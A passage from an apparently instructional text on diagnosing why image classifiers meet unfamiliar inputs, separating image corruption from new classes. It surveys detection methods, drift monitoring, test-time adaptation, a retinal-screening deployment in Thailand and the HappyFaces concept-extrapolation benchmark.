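Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared detector scores on five kinds of unfamiliar image, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set. Three kinds were CIFAR-10 photographs altered with adversarial noise, a left-right flip or a black patch over about a fifth of the picture. The other two were new classes, butterflies and handwritten digits. Ten standard detectors separated these images from ordinary CIFAR-10 images fairly well, with average AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.84, but the scores of the five kinds overlapped heavily with one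 another.

The scores did contain some information about the kind of image. Flipped and adversarial images scored closest to ordinary ones and the new classes scored higher, in much the same order for every detector. To measure how much this helps, the researchers trained a small neural network on labelled examples of all five kinds to predict the kind from a detector's score. It was right 50% of the time with the Mahalanobis distance and 38% with MSP. Guessing would be right 20% of the time if the five kinds were equally common.

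### What one score can hide

Jaziri and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Let $\phi(x)$ be the detector score and $P$ the in-distribution. Suppose that several images share each score in some range that occurs with positive probability. Their proposition is that there are then two other distributions, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, that differ from $P$ and from each other, but $\phi(X)$ has the same distribution under all three, so no test that uses only the score can tell them apart.

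The proof takes the images that share a score and splits them into two groups. $Q_1$ makes the first group rarer and the second more common, and $Q_2$ does the opposite. The total probability of each score stays the same. Four images are enough to show this, with a score that depends only on the animal:

| Image | Score | $P$ | $Q_1$ | $Q_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright dog | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
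| Dim dog | 1 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Bright cat | 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Dim cat | 2 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

Under each distribution, half the images score 1 and half score 2. Three quarters of the images are dim under $Q_1$ and a quarter are dim under $Q_2$, but the scores do not show this difference.

The proposition shows that some pair of distributions is indistinguishable, but not that sensor noise and foxes are such a pair. The proof builds $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ entirely from images that can occur under $P$, so neither contains any missing structure in the sense used here. It also describes a detector that can't detect a shift, whereas the detectors in the experiment detected the shifts but couldn't distinguish between them. A closer model of the experiment would be a detector that gives every ordinary image a score of 1, and gives noisy dogs and foxes each a score of 3 half the time and 5 the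 other half. That detector has a perfect AUROC for detecting shift but can't tell noise from foxes.

The proof also works if the score is a list of 100 numbers instead of a single number, as long as different images can share the same list. A small CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a much shorter summary will usually leave something out. Adding measurements can still help a great deal in practice, but experiments are needed to find out how much.

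### DISC

The researchers' own method, DISC, replaces the single score with many measurements. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images, and trains it only on in-distribution images. For a new image $x$, the steps are:

1. Add random noise of strength $\sigma$ to get $x_\sigma$.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise, which gives $D_\sigma(x_\sigma)$.
3. Compare the two images in several ways, including the difference between pixels, the similarity of local structure, the difference a person would perceive, and the change in texture.
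4. Repeat this for other noise strengths, 20 in all for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet.
5. Join the results into one vector and classify it.

Each entry in the vector has the form

$$\phi_\sigma^{(m)}(x) = d^{(m)}\big(x_\sigma, D_\sigma(x_\sigma)\big),$$

where $d^{(m)}$ is one of the ways of comparing images. Six of them at 20 strengths would give 120 numbers. The strengths matter because light noise hides only fine detail, while heavy noise hides almost everything and forces the model to rebuild the overall shape from what it learned in training. Sensor grain should therefore affect other parts of the vector than an unfamiliar animal does.

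Jaziri and colleagues tried two ways of identifying the kind of shift. The first was a small network trained on labelled examples of every kind. The second was clustering, which grouped the vectors without labels, though the researchers set the number of groups and afterwards used the labels to match groups with kinds. The table gives the share of images assigned to the right kind. For ImageNet, the five kinds were corrupted images, hard natural photographs, new classes, CIFAR-10 images and handwritten digits.

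| Measurements used | CIFAR-10, labelled | CIFAR-10, clustered | ImageNet, labelled | ImageNet, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| All ordinary scores joined | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| DISC | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

On CIFAR-10, combining the scores of ten ordinary detectors worked as well as DISC when labelled examples were available. This is useful for a team that already computes several scores, because DISC has to run a diffusion model many times per image. DISC had a large advantage on ImageNet, but the ordinary detectors performed poorly there, with most of their average AUROCs close to 0.5. Shrinking the images to 64 × 64 pixels may have contributed to their poor performance.

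DISC barely detected the corrupted ImageNet images, with an AUROC of 0.56, and a method that usually misses damage can hardly diagnose it reliably. However, the severity of the corruption varied, and many of the images may have been only slightly damaged.

Most of DISC's benefit came from comparing images in several ways. On ImageNet, pixel differences alone gave a labelled accuracy of 0.39, compared with 0.62 for the full set of comparisons. Using only the best single noise strength lowered the accuracy by about four percentage points, so a version with one or two strengths might use less compute and keep most of the accuracy.

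These accuracies don't directly measure how well the network distinguishes corruption from missing structure, because each "kind" is one dataset or one alteration. Confusing a flipped image with an adversarial one counts as an error even though both are altered photographs of known classes, so a two-way diagnosis could be more accurate than 71%. But the datasets also differ in ways that make the task easier. As Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out, collections far from the training data usually combine new classes with a large change in appearance. A network can recognise handwritten digits by their black background without detecting that a digit is a new class. A fairer test would use sharp photographs of foxes and blurred photographs of dogs, taken with the same cameras. It would then add types of damage and new classes that the network had not seen when it learned to identify the kinds.

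### A density and a series of questions

The other two designs avoid labelled examples of corruption. In *HYBOOD*, Lee, Ahn and Choe (2025) used only in-distribution images to train a simple classifier together with a normalizing flow, a model that assigns each image a probability density. They hoped that ordinary images would have the highest density, corrupted images a lower density and images of new classes the lowest.

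When the ordinary images were handwritten digits and the new classes were pictures of clothing, the density clearly separated the two. With CIFAR-10 and house numbers, it separated them only partly. Digits with fog, impulse noise or stripes were farther from ordinary digits than the clothing was, contrary to the expected order. For the mildest changes, ordinary digits lay between the altered digits and the clothing. A fixed rule such as "middling density means corruption" would therefore misdiagnose the worst damage.

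HYBOOD also ranks kinds of corruption by difficulty. It measures how far a corruption moves the model's internal features, how much information those features still share with the features of the training images, and how complex the images are. It then adds each corruption's ranks on the three measures, and lower totals mean harder corruptions. Fog was the hardest for digits, ranking fifth, fourth and first for a total of 10. Unaltered digits scored 43 and resized ones 46, so resized digits ranked as easier than unaltered ones. The ranking can help a team decide which corruption to test first, but it applies to a whole collection with the same known corruption, so it can't diagnose a single image from a camera.

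Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *SeNeDiF-OOD*, ask a series of yes-or-no questions instead. Their test case is MonuMAI, an app that names the architectural style of a monument and knows four styles. An image has to pass four gates:

1. Is it a colour photograph of a real scene?
2. Does it show a building?
3. Is the building a monument?
4. Is the style one of the four that the app knows?

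Rejection at the fourth gate suggests a new class, and experts can collect such images to extend the app. An image rejected at the second gate is probably a user's mistake. Knowing which gate rejected an image is much more useful than knowing only that it was rejected. The gates don't require a list of every unfamiliar style, but they do require a lot of other data, including 50,000 images of buildings and 50,000 of other things for the second gate alone.

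Each gate was right 92–94% of the time on its own question. On a test set of 6,354 images, of which 1,038 showed known styles, the full system accepted 76% of the known-style images, compared with 90% for the original app. However, the share of accepted images that showed known styles rose from 41% to 88%. By those figures, the number of wrongly accepted images fell from about 1,300 to a little over 100, while about 140 more known-style images were rejected. Every extra gate adds another chance of rejecting a known-style image, so a long series of gates suits an app where a false rejection does little harm.

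Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues list degraded images as a separate kind of unfamiliar input, but none of the four gates checks image quality. They report that the second or third gate typically rejects photographs with heavy blur or low light. The system may then reject a blurred Gothic cathedral as "not a building". Rejecting the image is sensible, but the reason given is wrong, and a user who believed it would not think to take a sharper picture. A quality gate at the start would help, and a team could train it on images it had artificially degraded.

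### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, which may seem to offer a simpler way to tell corruption from missing structure. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the true probability of each label given the image. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing those probabilities, and should shrink with more training data. Corruption seems to match the aleatoric kind because blur removes evidence, while missing structure seems to match the epistemic kind.

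An ensemble of networks appears to measure both. As *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) describes, the epistemic part is the total uncertainty minus the aleatoric part. For entropy, this is the split shown earlier: the average uncertainty of the separate networks counts as aleatoric and their disagreement as epistemic. Here are five invented cases for two networks that know only "cat" and "dog":

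| Image | Probability of "dog" | Average uncertainty (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred dog | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Fox, networks disagree | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Fox, both networks unsure | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Fox, both networks say "dog" | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Dog with inverted colours | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The blurred dog and the first fox fit the shortcut. The second fox gives the same numbers as the blurred dog, and the third looks like an ordinary image. The inverted dog counts as corruption but gives the same numbers as the first fox. Inverting colours loses no information, so the uncertainty about that image is epistemic.

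The unsure fox is a realistic case. In *Are All Outliers Alike?*, Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) showed a CIFAR-10 classifier pictures of seas, roads, bees and butterflies, none of which are CIFAR-10 classes. Some landed far from every known class in the network's feature space. Others landed between two classes, one between cats and frogs and another between airplanes and automobiles. They count the uncertainty in these in-between cases as aleatoric because the classifier could confuse the image with either class. Under their taxonomy, a new class can therefore produce either kind of uncertainty.

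Kaur and colleagues also found that different scores catch different outliers. On an artificial dataset with two classes and three clusters of outliers, a test of whether an image's nearest neighbours share a label caught 15% of the outliers, at a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary points. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised this to 54%, adding a separate model of each class to 96%, and adding the softmax score to nearly 100%. Their final detector adds the measurements into one score, which is reasonable for detection, but a team that wants to diagnose the shift should keep them separate.

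Recent work gives reasons to doubt that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be measured separately. *Position* (2025) discusses an experiment with an ensemble trained on ImageNet, in which the two estimates were almost perfectly correlated. Each was also about as good as the other at detecting OOD inputs and at predicting where human labellers disagree. If the estimates rise and fall together, comparing them can't reveal why an image is unusual. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) likewise warns that the estimates are often coupled in programs that outline objects in medical images, and that the epistemic part can vanish as networks grow.

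The concepts are still useful for thinking about remedies. *JUCAL* notes that people sometimes call aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible", although measuring additional features can reduce it. A second photograph from a steadier camera does this. More training images would help with an inverted dog, and also with a fox if someone adds the label "fox". But the terms refer to causes of uncertainty, which an ensemble's two numbers only roughly estimate. *Position* recommends starting from the practical task and choosing whichever estimates help with it. Here, that means testing the estimates on damaged images of known classes and on clean images of structures left out of training.

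### Two measurements and four cases

A more direct approach is to measure the quality of the image and the unfamiliarity of its content separately. For quality, a team can train a small network to estimate the severity of damage, using the graded images from its corruption test. For unfamiliarity, it can use a distance in feature space or compare the image with a long list of words, as in the CLIP example. The two results give four cases:

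| | Content looks familiar | Content looks unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| **Good image quality** | probably an ordinary image | probably missing structure |
| **Poor image quality** | probably corruption alone | corruption, perhaps with missing structure |

A sharp photograph of a dog belongs in the top left, a slightly blurred dog in the bottom left, and a sharp fox in the top right. A dog in a raincoat should also appear in the top right if the features respond to the raincoat. Its label is still "dog", so a position in the top right doesn't establish that an image's class is new.

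The bottom right is the difficult case. A blurred fox belongs there, but a badly blurred dog can end up there too, because blur also changes the features. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that semantic and covariate shifts can be entangled in a single shift, each with its own severity. A diagnostic system should therefore report both measurements rather than a single label such as "corrupted" or "novel".

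The team can make the bottom right more informative by comparing each image with known-class images that are equally blurred. Suppose 95% of sharp images of known classes have an unfamiliarity score below 10, and 95% of moderately blurred ones have a score below 18. A moderately blurred image that scores 15 is above the limit for sharp images but normal for its level of blur, while one that scores 22 is unusual even for a moderately blurred image. The team can measure the limit for each severity by blurring its own labelled images.

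To see how much this helps, take the deployment of 10,000 images in which 200 show foxes, and suppose that a tenth of all images are blurred. Assume that the quality measurement makes no mistakes. The unfamiliarity test flags 5% of known animals at either quality, 80% of sharp foxes and 30% of blurred ones. The results are:

| Quality and content | Known animals | Foxes | Share of foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
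| Good, familiar | 8,379 | 36 | 0.4% |
| Good, unfamiliar | 441 | 144 | 25% |
| Poor, familiar | 931 | 14 | 1.5% |
| Poor, unfamiliar | 49 | 6 | 11% |

With one limit for all images, the test might flag 40% of blurred known animals and 60% of blurred foxes. The last row would contain 392 known animals and 12 foxes, and the share of foxes would fall to 3%. Matching the limit to the severity of the blur finds fewer blurred foxes, but foxes make up a larger share of the blurred images it flags. Even so, three quarters of the sharp images that look unfamiliar are known animals, because foxes are rare. The table sorts images by likely cause but can't confirm the cause for any one image.

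The two measurements can also affect each other. A photograph of a smooth wall contains few sharp edges, so a crude quality score may rate it as blurred, and sand can look like sensor noise. A quality network trained only on cats and dogs may misjudge the coat of an unfamiliar animal. The team should therefore also run the quality measurement on clean images of left-out structures, because if sharp foxes are rated as damaged, they will be placed in the wrong row.

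The scheme does not handle some images. A bare dumbbell may look familiar because all its parts are familiar. Adversarial noise changes an image's features while its quality still appears good, so it resembles missing structure. A completely black image has such low quality that its unfamiliarity score is meaningless, and the system should report the content as unknown.

### Restoring the image and scoring it again

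Another way to examine the bottom row is to repair the image and measure its unfamiliarity again. If a blurred photograph of a dog scores 15 before a program removes the blur and 6 afterward, blur was probably the whole problem. If a blurred photograph of a fox scores 24 before restoration and 21 afterward, the content is probably new. The test is attractive because it needs no second photograph. But it seems that no one has published a trial of it for telling corruption from missing structure, and research on restoration gives strong reasons for caution.

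Blur removes information, so many sharp images could have produced the same blurred one. Let $y$ be the blurred image. A restoration program based on probability looks for a sharp image $x$ that is likely given $y$:

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\,p(x).$$

The factor $p(y \mid x)$ measures how well $x$ explains the blurred picture, and $p(x)$ is what the program learned about images in training. If it was trained only on cats and dogs and learned their distribution perfectly, then $p(x) = 0$ for every fox, and the program will choose a cat or a dog however well a fox explains the blurred picture. A real diffusion model doesn't assign foxes a probability of exactly zero, but it still favours images like those in its training data. The restored image then looks like a sharp dog, its unfamiliarity score drops, and the test reports only corruption.

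*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes two errors of this kind. Some restored images contain visibly wrong details, such as distorted anatomy. Others contain plausible details that the damaged image doesn't support. The second error is worse for this test because a convincing dog wouldn't get a high unfamiliarity score, whereas an implausible animal still might.

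A restored image can be wrong and still match the blurred input when it is blurred again. If a blur replaces both pixels in each neighbouring pair with their average, the pairs (2, 8), (8, 2) and (5, 5) all become (5, 5), so all three pass this check. *HalluGen* (2025), which creates restoration errors on purpose to test for them, calls errors that pass such a check "extrinsic hallucinations". If the blur removed the details that distinguish a fox from a dog, both animals are consistent with the blurred picture.

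Programs that repair only part of an image carry the same risk. In *Support-guided OOD Removal with Diffusion* (2026), the user marks the damaged area and a diffusion model trained on clean data fills it in. The method needs no model of what the damage looks like, which is convenient for a scratch or a patch of dirt, but it treats whatever is marked as damage. It may replace a raincoat with fur if an anomaly detector marks the raincoat, or turn a fox into a dog if the mark covers the fox's head.

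A team can measure how often this happens by testing with structures it has left out of training, such as foxes. It blurs sharp photographs of known animals and foxes, restores them, and scores the sharp, blurred and restored versions. Suppose restoration brings the score below the limit for 90% of blurred known animals and 70% of blurred foxes. A drop is only about 1.3 times as likely for a known animal as for a fox, so it is weak evidence that corruption is the only problem. A score that stays high is three times as likely for a fox. But of the 1,000 blurred images in the deployment above, 98 of known animals and 6 of foxes would keep a high score, so most of the images that still score high would be pictures of cats and dogs that the program had failed to repair.

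A restoration model trained on a wide range of images is less likely to turn a fox into a dog, though it may still paint over a structure that is rare in all kinds of images. If running the restoration several times with different random noise produces a fox in some versions and a dog in others, the blurred picture doesn't determine the animal. Agreement between runs is less conclusive, because every run uses the same model and can make the same mistake. The system should always keep the original image so that a reviewer can see what the camera recorded.

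## Acting on the diagnosis

A diagnosis affects both the image at hand and the images that come after it. A retake may rescue one blurred photograph, but if the lens is dirty, the next thousand will be blurred as well. For corruption, the team has four remedies:

1. Take the picture again.
2. Clean, adjust or replace the camera.
3. Retrain the classifier on images with similar damage.
4. Let the classifier adapt to the damage while it is in use.

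In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) list adjusting the sensor, switching to a backup sensor and removing noise with software as possible responses. They warn that a backup sensor or noise removal won't help if the picture is good but its content is unfamiliar, such as pedestrians in winter clothes when the training images came from summer. If the object belongs to no known class, the recovery plan shouldn't depend on getting a better prediction.

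### Retakes in the Thai clinics

A deployment in Thailand showed how much trouble a retake can cause. Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and results could take ten weeks. Google's classifier could in principle give results in ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed the nurses who used the classifier at eleven clinics.

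The developers had trained the classifier on high-quality scans, so they added a check that rejected poor ones. The check rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work. Some nurses lost time trying to retake or edit the images. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

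The earlier example assumed that a retake took little effort and removed most of the damage. Neither was true here, because a second picture in the same dark room is likely to be dark too. A better lamp would probably have helped more than repeated attempts. Google's team also considered making the classifier more robust to imperfect images.

Simply accepting more images would have been risky. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019) cites a finding that half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease. One plausible reason is that cataracts, which are themselves a disease, cloud the photograph. This clouding is evidence about the patient, and neither better lighting nor a retake will remove it. Nurses were frustrated when they believed that a rejected scan showed a healthy eye, and they may often have been right. The same paper found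 that human readers called from 3% to 27% of images ungradable, so where to set the quality threshold is partly a matter of judgement.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a later trial of the classifier on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The classifier found 91.4% of the vision-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images, and raised about as many false alarms. It's unclear how much trouble image quality still caused, because the 31.5% of patients referred include those with disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight.

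Image quality remains a practical problem. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Dobson, Jin and Whittaker, 2026) describes a pilot in which lay health workers took the pictures. The AI couldn't use inexact images, so patients might have had to come back. The workers needed several weeks of on-site support before they felt confident, and a team should plan for such support with any system that rejects poor images.

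### What a stream of images reveals

Averaging detector scores over many images can show that a camera needs repair while the wear is still slight. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (Techapanurak and Okatani, 2021) considers an outdoor surveillance camera whose pictures slowly get worse. Suppose detector scores on good images average 6, with a standard deviation of 2, and early wear raises the average to 6.5. A single image can't reveal this, because scores of 6.5 were common before. The average score of 400 independent images has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{400} = 0.1$, so the 0.5 rise is five standard errors.

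Techapanurak and Okatani use the average score to predict the classifier's error rate:

$$\bar{S} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i), \qquad \widehat{\text{err}} = f(\bar{S}).$$

They learn $f$ from labelled images they have deliberately corrupted, and the system raises an alarm if the predicted error rate exceeds a target. They fitted $f$ on six kinds of corruption and tested it on thirteen others. On ImageNet, the predicted error rate was off by an average of 4.6 percentage points with MSP and 15.1 with Mahalanobis distance. They explain that Mahalanobis distance can treat an image as an anomaly even when the classifier gets it right.

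Predictions were less accurate for real changes of camera. The researchers trained classifiers on product pictures from Amazon, fitted $f$ on damaged versions of those pictures, and applied it to groups of 50 images from a webcam and a digital camera. With a pretrained network and MSP, the prediction was off by 10.6 points on average. If the system predicts an error rate of 15%, the true rate could easily be 5% or 25%. The prediction is accurate enough to justify checking the camera, but not to certify that the classifier is safe.

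Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, compare the whole distribution of scores instead of the average. They take a reference window of ordinary images and a window of recent ones, and apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each value $s$, let $F(s)$ be the share of images in a window that score $s$ or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two windows:

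$$D = \max_s \big|F_{\text{new}}(s) - F_{\text{ref}}(s)\big|.$$

If 90% of reference images score below 8 and only 75% of recent ones do, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is at least 0.15. With 500 independent images in each window, chance produces a gap above about 0.09 only 5% of the time, so 0.15 is strong evidence of a change. With 100 in each, that threshold rises to about 0.19, and a gap of 0.15 is weak evidence. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a window of 500 frames may contain much less evidence than 500 separate photographs.

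The test needs no labels, but it responds to harmless changes. If cats usually score higher than dogs, a week with more cats will shift the distribution of scores. A sensible response to an alarm is therefore to label a random sample of recent images. With 200 labeled images, the team can estimate an accuracy near 90% to within about four percentage points.

The reference window matters when the change is gradual. If the average score rises by 0.05 a week, comparing each week with the one before may never trigger an alarm. Comparing each week with the month after installation will trigger one, but with that reference, winter may trigger one too. If there are several cameras, comparing them helps to separate the causes. A change in only one camera suggests dirt or a fault, while a change in all of them at once suggests weather or a software update.

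Window tests are much worse at finding missing structure. If a share $w$ of the new images comes from the distribution $q$ with the missing structure and the rest are ordinary, then

$$F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{ref}} = w\,(F_q - F_{\text{ref}}),$$

so the true gap can't exceed $w$, however strange the new images are. For a structure in one image out of 1,000, each window would need about 3.7 million images before a gap of that size reached the 5% limit. Dirt on a lens moves nearly every score, while a rare new object adds a few high scores at the end of the distribution, and finding those still requires looking at individual images.

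### Training on the damage

If the damage keeps coming back and nobody can fix the camera, the team can train the classifier to cope with the damage. To do this, the team applies the damage function $c(x, e)$ to labelled training images, with a random severity each time, and keeps the labels. It should leave many images undamaged, or the classifier may get worse on clear days. Training can't help once dirt, like thick fog, hides the animal completely.

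Training also changes what the detector flags. A classifier trained on thousands of blurred dog images may produce ordinary scores for them, which is desirable if it now classifies them correctly. So the team has to repeat the severity test and set the threshold again.

### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation changes the classifier after deployment, using the unlabelled images that it receives. The simplest version adjusts the normalisation inside the network. Many networks rescale each feature $h$ with a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $d$ stored from training:

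$$\hat{h} = \frac{h - m}{d}.$$

Suppose that $m = 10$ and $d = 2$, so a feature value of 12 becomes +1. If poor light halves every value of this feature, the 12 arrives as 6 and becomes −2, so the later layers would receive a quite different input. Recent images would have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. If those numbers replace the stored ones, the 6 becomes +1 and the damage has no effect.

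Real damage is rarely so regular. The method also assumes that recent images show roughly the same mix of classes as the training set. If the last hundred images all show cats, subtracting their mean can remove the features that identify them as cats.

Another version also changes some of the network's weights, usually the few that scale and shift the normalised features. It adjusts them to lower the entropy of the predictions,

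$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

which makes the classifier more confident. The reasoning is that confident predictions tend to be right, so a change that restores confidence may also restore accuracy. But the entropy doesn't depend on the true label. Calling every image "dog" with complete confidence gives an entropy of zero, and adaptation can drift towards such a solution if it runs for long without a check.

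New classes in the stream make this worse. Suppose the classifier gives a fox a probability of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat". The entropy is 0.97 bits, and a detector that flags images with a top probability below 0.7 catches the fox. If adaptation raises "dog" to 0.95, the entropy falls to 0.29 bits and the detector misses the fox. The adaptation has lowered the entropy as intended, even though no available label is right. The classifier uses the same weights for every image, so adapting them to foxes can also change its predictions for cats and dogs.

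Two possible remedies are to leave suspicious images out of the updates, or to raise the entropy of the classifier's predictions on them instead of lowering it. Both depend on telling a blurred dog from a fox, and the common scores are poor at that. Suppose a stream has 900 blurred cats and dogs and 100 foxes, and a filter removes 40% of the blurred animals and 60% of the foxes. The remaining 580 images include 40 foxes, so the share of foxes falls only from 10% to 7%. The filter has probably also removed the most heavily damaged images, which the classifier most needed to adapt to.

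Adaptation therefore suits settings where the damage is persistent and of a known kind and new classes are rare, such as a fixed camera in fog. Even there, it's safer to compute the detector score with an unchanged copy of the original classifier, so that errors introduced by adaptation don't distort the score. The team should also test the adapted version regularly on a small labelled set and go back to the original weights if accuracy falls.

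### How few flagged images are new

Missing structure needs people to look at images, and the amount of work depends mostly on how rare the structure is. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 images contain a new structure. A detector catches 60% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others, so it flags 60 images that contain the structure and 4,995 that don't. The share of flagged images that are real finds is

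$$\frac{60}{60 + 4{,}995} = 1.2\%.$$

At 30 seconds an image, reviewing all 5,055 takes 42 hours, or 42 minutes for each new image found. The other 40 new images are among the 94,945 that nobody reviews. The detector is still useful, because 5,055 images chosen at random would contain only about five new ones.

A detection rate of 60% is also optimistic. In the ImageNet tests described earlier, MSP detected only about a third of unfamiliar images at the same false alarm rate.

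When a condition is rare, many positive results are wrong, even from an accurate system that looks for a known disease. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, studied a classifier that found 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the other patients. Only 3.7% of the patients had severe disease, so 50.7% of the positive results were correct. The new structure in the example above is 37 times rarer than severe disease was in this study.

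A stricter threshold can help, depending on the purpose of the review. Suppose it lowers the false alarm rate to 0.5% and the detection rate to 30%. The detector then flags about 530 images, 30 of them correctly, and the review takes under four and a half hours. If every missed image could hurt someone, losing half of the finds is a serious problem. But a team that only wants to learn whether foxes have started to appear needs a few clear examples, so 30 finds in an afternoon are much better than 60 in a week.

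Images that the detector didn't flag need some checking too. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a design for English eye screening in which people assess every positive result and a random 10% of the negative ones. This is a good way to estimate how often the classifier misses a known disease, but a slow way to find a rare structure. Here, people would have to check about 9,500 of the 94,945 unflagged images to find four that show the new structure.

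### From flagged images to a decision

Grouping similar images can reduce the work. The team removes near-duplicates, such as frames from the same few seconds of video, and uses a clustering program to group images with similar features. A person then looks at a sample from each group. If the program divides the 5,055 images into 50 groups of about 101, and the reviewer looks at ten from each, reviewing those 500 images takes about four hours.

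If all 60 new images land in one group, about six of the ten sampled from it will show the new structure, and the reviewer will almost certainly notice it. If they are spread evenly across the groups, the reviewer will see about six in the whole sample, scattered among ordinary images. Grouping therefore helps most when the features respond to the new structure, which is also when the detector is most likely to flag it. Features from a different pretrained model may separate images that the classifier's features mix.

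For each group, a person has to decide what it shows:

| What the group shows | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new class that the system should know | foxes, for a wildlife camera | add the label and collect examples |
| A variant of a known class | dogs in raincoats | label them "dog" and add them to training |
| Something outside the system's purpose | a sofa, for an app that names dog breeds | keep rejecting it |
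| Damaged pictures | dogs behind a dirty lens | use the remedies for corruption |
| A case that the label doesn't settle | a fork with two tines | agree on a rule before anyone labels more |

The sofa example comes from Techapanurak and Okatani, who separate irrelevant inputs from new classes that a system should learn later, such as a rare insect in an app meant to cover all insects. They didn't try to make a detector tell the two apart, which would have been difficult because the difference depends on what the developers want the app to do. The same picture of a fox could be a new class for a wildlife camera and irrelevant to an app for dog owners.

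### Labels that cannot settle the question

Sometimes the people who decide must supply information that no amount of existing data contains. The company Aligned AI built the HappyFaces image dataset to study this, and describes it in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. The dataset turns Armstrong's smiling-face example into a test. Word and expression always agree in the labelled images, while the unlabelled images include all four combinations of the two.

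A classifier that reads the word and one that reads the face both get every labelled image right. Write $D$ for the labelled data. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{word} \mid D)}{P(\text{face} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{word})}{P(D \mid \text{face})} \times \frac{P(\text{word})}{P(\text{face})} = 1 \times \frac{P(\text{word})}{P(\text{face})}.$$

More labels of the same kind therefore leave the odds unchanged. But if labellers are wrong 2% of the time, a single label on an image where word and face conflict changes them by a factor of 0.98/0.02, or 49.

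The unlabelled images show that the word and the face don't always match, so an algorithm can learn both rules and find the images on which they disagree. It can't learn from these images which rule the developers meant, so Aligned AI proposes that the algorithm produce both classifiers and then ask a person about a conflicting image. One answer applies to all such images, as with the question about the dumbbell's arm.

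One question is enough only if these two rules are the only candidates. "Happy" could also require both a smile and the word, or just one of them:

| Image | Word | Face | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "HAPPY", smiling | happy | happy | happy | happy |
| "SAD", not smiling | sad | sad | sad | sad |
| "HAPPY", not smiling | happy | sad | sad | happy |
| "SAD", smiling | sad | happy | sad | happy |

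All four rules fit the labelled images. If a person says that the unsmiling "HAPPY" face is sad, the second and third rules both still fit, so the team also has to ask about the smiling "SAD" face. With three yes-or-no features that always agree in training, six combinations are missing and 64 rules fit. Most of these rules are odd, and a person can rule out many of them at once by saying "ignore the writing".

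The benchmark scores an algorithm on both tasks, using a test set where the four combinations are equally common. Two copies of the word reader would get all the words and half the faces right, for an average of 75%, so only scores above that mean much. Aligned AI's own method, then unpublished, scored 92.5% when a tenth of the unlabelled images were conflicting. This result is promising, but the case was easy because the designers knew there were two features to find, and conflicting images were a hundred times more common than the new structure in the base-rate example.

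In the comments below the post, one reader asks how to stop people from cropping the picture so that one network sees only the text and the other only the face. Cropping would be cheating in the benchmark because it uses a person's knowledge of what the features are. Another reader replies that he would want such knowledge built into a product. He is right, and a team that wants to classify expressions should remove the text. A method like Aligned AI's is for features that nobody noticed in time.

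Aligned AI describes HappyFaces as a toy model of "model splintering" in deployed systems, where a concept works as a single idea until new cases split it into several. "Happy" was one idea while the word and the face agreed, and became two when they conflicted. Often people know which part they meant but never had to say so, as with the arm on the dumbbell, and a few labels are enough to specify it. But if they have never thought about whether two tines make a fork, labellers will disagree, and collecting more labels won't resolve the disagreement. The team then has to choose a definition that suits the system's purpose.

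### Adding examples and retraining

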